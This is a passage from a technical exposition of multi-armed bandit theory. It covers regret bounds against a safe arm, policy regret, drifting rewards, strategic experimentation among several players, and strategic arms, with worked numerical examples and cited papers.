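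If the safe arm still yields an average reward of μ0 in every round, a player using an algorithm like Exp3 falls at most R_T behind it in expectation, whatever the risky arms do. The player is guaranteed to beat the safe arm in expectation only if a single arm's total reward over the T rounds exceeds T · μ0 by more than R_T, and there may be no such arm.

Suppose the safe arm pays 0.5 per round. Arm A pays 0.9 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0.1 in each of the next 5,000, and arm B does the reverse. After 5,000 rounds, the loss-based version of Exp3 guarantees a surplus of at least 1,742 units over the safe arm. After 10,000 rounds, all three arms have the same total, and the guarantee is only that the player is no more than 364 units behind. The player may keep favouring A for much of the second half, because B's total catches up only at the end. Switching from A to B after round 5,000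 would have earned 9,000 units, compared with 5,000 from any single arm. With fixed means, a player past the break-even horizon stays ahead on average, but here the player can lose the lead.

### When rewards depend on earlier choices

The bound compares the player's total with what one arm would have earned in the rounds as they occurred. This makes sense if the player's choices have no effect on later rewards. But a shop that keeps changing its prices may drive customers away, so a different choice today would also have changed tomorrow's rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret then compares the player with an impossible alternative, in which the player uses another arm but the environment still responds to the original choices.

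They propose policy regret instead. This is the total that the best single arm would have earned if the player had chosen it in every round, given the reactions those choices would have caused, minus the player's expected total.

No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every possible reaction. With five arms, at least one arm has a probability of 1/5 or more of being chosen in the first round. Suppose all arms pay 0 in every later round if the player starts with that arm, and 1 if the player starts with any other. Ordinary regret is zero, since all arms pay the same in each round. Policy regret is at least (T − 1)/5, because a player who started with another arm and stayed there would have earned 1 in every later round.

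This problem does not affect the comparison with the safe arm if that arm's mean is μ0 whatever the player did before. Playing it throughout would have earned T · μ0 under either definition, so Exp3's bound still limits the loss against it to R_T. The bound does not show what the player would have earned from another course of play.

More is possible if rewards depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. A cost for switching arms, for example, depends on just one earlier choice. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, play one arm throughout each block, and give the algorithm only the block's average. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most

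τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The second term covers the first m rounds of each block, when rewards still depend on the previous arm, and the last term covers an unfinished block. With Exp3 and the best block length, the total is about (m + 1) · (7K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

If playing the best arm throughout would earn 0.1 per round more than the safe arm, then with five arms and m = 1 the bound guarantees a gain only after about 450,000 rounds. When rewards do not depend on the past, Exp3's bound guarantees a gain after 5,530 rounds. No algorithm can reduce the power of T in general, because later work on switching costs proved a lower bound of order T^(2/3), as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) note in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*.

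### A safe action and a joint action

When another player is learning too, rewards can depend on past play. Suppose two players each choose between a safe action, which pays 0.5 whatever the other does, and a joint action, which pays 0.9 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. If both always play safe, neither has any ordinary regret, because a player who switched alone to the joint action would have earned nothing. If both always choose the joint action, they also have no regret, and each earns 0.4 more per round.

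Two learning players may well both end up choosing the safe action. If each starts by choosing each action with probability 1/2, the joint action gives an average reward of 0.45, slightly less than the safe one. As one player chooses the safe action more often, the other's average reward from the joint action falls further.

One player could change this by persisting with the joint action. Suppose the first player always chooses it and the second uses Exp3. The second then faces two arms that pay 0.5 and 0.9, and by Exp3's bound makes at most about 7.7√T safe choices on average. The first player earns 0.5 less than the safe income in each of those rounds and 0.4 more in every other round. The surplus is therefore at least about 0.4T − 7√T, which is positive from about 304 rounds and reaches 3,300 units by round 10,000. A player who always plays safe against the same partner has no ordinary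 regret, but has a policy regret of at least 3,300 over those 10,000 rounds.

Arora and colleagues (2018) prove that two players who both use algorithms such as Exp3 also have sublinear policy regret. This does not contradict the example, because the theorem covers changes to only the last m choices, where m is much smaller than √T. Exp3 is stable, meaning that such a short change in the other player's behaviour hardly affects it. Changing the partner's behaviour in the example takes some multiple of √T rounds.

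### Rewards that drift

When rewards change over time without reacting to the player, dynamic regret measures how far the player falls short of choosing the best arm in every round. No algorithm can in general limit this regret to the usual logarithmic amount for each period between changes unless it knows when the changes occur.

Logarithmic regret requires the player to leave inferior arms unplayed for longer and longer periods. An arm played N times in T rounds must go unplayed for some stretch of about T/N rounds. If it becomes the best arm at the start of that stretch, the player loses an amount proportional to T/N. If it never improves, the player loses an amount proportional to N by playing it. At least one of these losses is of order √T.

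In *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, Suk (2024) shows that if the gaps between K arms can change by up to d per round over a long game, the smallest worst-case regret is of order (K · d)^(1/3) per round. With five arms and d = 0.00001, a change of at most 0.1 in 10,000 rounds, this is 0.037 per round, ignoring constants. Playing longer does not reduce this regret, so if the best arm of each round beats the safe arm by less than that amount on average, no horizon guarantees the player a gain.

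Faster rates are possible when some arm stays good throughout. Suk calls this a "safe arm", whether or not its mean is known. In the simplest version of the definition, an arm is safe if its total shortfall against the best arm of each round stays below √(Kn) over every stretch of n rounds, so it need not be the best in any round. In the five-arm example, the arm with the known mean of 0.5 falls 0.1 short in every round, so it stops being safe in this sense after 500 rounds.

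When there is such an arm, the player can choose at random among the remaining arms and drop any that falls clearly behind another over some interval. The regret of this strategy is, up to constants, no larger than the sum of the logarithmic regrets for the separate periods. It can be much smaller, because it need not grow with the number of changes. It also stays within order √(KT ln T), and the player need not know how often rewards change.

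Slow drift alone guarantees such an arm only if the gaps, and their rates of change over the whole game, stay below √(K/T), which is 0.022 for K = 5 arms and T = 10,000 rounds. With gaps that small, even a player who chooses at random loses at most 224 units.

### A single change

Standard algorithms can fail after the rewards change just once. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that explore-then-commit, UCB and a rule that explores at random with a fixed probability all have linear regret in the worst case. They use the term "belief inertia" for the way old observations keep a player from revising a ranking of the arms.

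The construction for UCB uses five arms and 10,000 rounds. All arms pay 0 for the first 1,500 rounds, so the player tries each of them 300 times. Then one arm starts to pay 1 and the other four 0.25. All indices are equal at that moment, so the player picks one of the four worse arms with probability 4/5. That arm's average rises quickly enough to keep its index above those of the other arms, which no longer change, and the player stays with it for the remaining 8,500 rounds. Expected regret is at least 5,100.

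Adding a safe arm with mean 0.5 limits the loss. If the player fixes that arm's index at 0.5, each risky arm's index drops below it after 74 plays. The player has then earned 185 units less than the safe arm would have given. This gap stops growing, but the player never discovers the arm that now gives a reward of 1.

UCB1's index contains ln t, which keeps rising, instead of ln T, so the player would go back to the risky arms and find the better one by about round 1,600. But the player retries them less and less often. An arm that has always given a reward of 0 is retried only when the number of rounds has grown by about 13 per cent since its last trial. If the arm improved just after a trial at round 8,000, the player would not notice for more than 1,000 rounds.

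Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent observations. With a short window the player keeps forgetting which arm is better, and with a long one the old rewards still mislead after a change. Mendelson and Tadmor show that no window length avoids both problems. For every choice, there is a case with at most one change in which regret is at least

(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)}.

This is only 83 units for five arms and 10,000 rounds, but it grows faster than necessary. EXP3.S, a version of Exp3 for changing rewards, has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on the same problems.

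### Learning from other people's trials

Several players may face the same choice between a safe and a risky arm, as when health authorities in different regions are deciding whether to adopt the same new drug. Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) describes two opposing effects when players can see each other's results. Each player is tempted to wait and learn from the others' trials, but the prospect of those future trials can also encourage a player to test now, so that their results arrive sooner.

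Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, calculate how much testing free-riding prevents. Their safe arm yields a steady income s. The risky arm is either good, with occasional successes and an average income of b, or bad, with no successes at all. The first success therefore proves that the arm is good, and until then everyone becomes more pessimistic. If N players cooperate, they should stop testing when the probability that the arm is good falls to

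ρs/((ρ + N)(b − s) + ρs),

where ρ is the discount rate divided by the success rate of a good arm. With s = 0.5, b = 1 and ρ = 1, a lone player stops at a probability of 1/3, two cooperating players at 1/4 and five at 1/7. If each player looks only to their own income and all use the same strategy, they stop at 1/3 however many they are. The encouragement effect is missing here, because a player whose trial succeeds already knows that the arm is good and has nothing more to learn from the others.

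Hiding the results can lead to more testing. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), two players take turns and see each other's choices but not the rewards. When one player stays with the risky arm, the other cannot tell whether that player has had a success or is still testing. The second player therefore remains more optimistic than after seeing a failure, and tests for longer. This gives the first player a reason to conceal failures by continuing.

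Renault and colleagues prove that the players try a bad arm at least as often as they would with public results. If neither player randomises, the number of trials is between one and two times the number that would be best for the pair. With public results, it is never higher than that best number and may be lower.

### Competitors, partners and neutral players

In *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2021), two players also see each other's choices but not each other's rewards. Competing players try to maximise their lead over the other player, cooperating players try to maximise the sum of both players' total rewards, and neutral players try to maximise their own total. The risky arm has Gittins index G, and the prior on its success rate has mean m, variance w and highest possible value M.

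Competing players explore less than a lone player. Suppose Bob stays with the safe arm until Alice first tries the risky one, waits one more round, and then copies her previous choice each round. Bob benefits from what she learns without giving up reward on the first trial. With discount factor γ, if μ0 is above (γm + G)/(1 + γ), Alice loses to this strategy on average, so neither player explores.

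With the same copying strategy, cooperating players should explore more than a lone player would. When μ0 equals G, Alice on her own is indifferent between the arms, but Bob's copying adds to the pair's total. They should therefore still explore when μ0 is slightly above G.

For a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, the formulas and proofs of Brânzei and Peres give the following limits.

| Players | Risky arm tried if μ0 is below | Risky arm not tried if μ0 is above |
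|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.538 | 0.607 |
| One player alone | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.703 in some equilibria |
| Cooperating | 0.712 | 0.974 |

The lower limit for competing players is m + γw/2, which is above the prior mean of 0.5, so they will sacrifice some immediate reward for information. They do so because a result stays private for at least one round. If they could see each other's rewards, they would do best to choose the arm with the higher current mean in every round. The upper limit for cooperating players is ((1 − γ)m + 2γM)/(1 + γ), and the proofs do not establish what they should do between 0.712 and 0.974.

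Neutral players learn from each other's choices. If μ0 lies between the value above which competitors never explore and the Gittins index, each neutral player earns strictly more on average than a lone player could. This holds in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where both players respond optimally at every stage and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Competing and neutral players eventually settle on the same arm, which may be the worse one, while cooperating players need not settle.

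In a game with a fixed horizon, competing players never explore if μ0 is above (m + M)/2, however long the game lasts. For a uniform prior, this limit is 0.75. Brânzei and Peres use a low-regret algorithm to show that a lone player should explore for any μ0 below M if the horizon is long enough. If regret is at most C√T, the break-even horizon is again (C/g)², but g is now ξ − μ0, where ξ is the expected mean of the better arm under the prior. With μ0 = 0.9, ξ is 0.905, and the loss-based Exp3 bound gives a horizon of about 222,000 rounds. A simple policy that drops the risky arm as soon as it fails within its first 18 plays breaks even after only 246 rounds, because it relies on the prior.

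### Arms that keep part of the reward

Sometimes the arms are also players, such as suppliers who each keep part of the value they produce and pass on the rest. The player choosing among them sees only the amount passed on. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2024), in *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms*, show that such arms can keep almost all the value.

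Each arm estimates the probability that the player's algorithm will choose it, and offers less when this probability is high. This spreads the player's choices almost evenly over the arms. No offer exceeds √(Kδ/T), where δ is the algorithm's regret bound, so the player's total income is at most of order √(KTδ). With five arms, 500,000 rounds and δ = √(T ln T), no offer exceeds 0.16, however productive the arms are. The player still has low regret, because regret is measured against the arms' offers, which are all low.

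The arms have little reason to stop sharing the plays equally. An arm that gets clearly less than an equal share starts to offer its full value. The best arm could then win the competition, but it would keep at most its lead over the second-best arm in each round. Sharing the plays gives it about 1/K of its mean per round, which is at least as much if its lead is no larger than that. The four risky arms of the example fail this condition because the good arm leads by 0.2 and a quarter of its mean is only 0.15. Earlier work required every arm to know the full history of the game, whereas here the arms only exchange information with their neighbours in a network.

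A safe arm outside this arrangement would protect the player, because low regret would then guarantee an income close to T · μ0. The player might still earn no surplus, since the other arms might need to offer only slightly more than μ0 to attract them.
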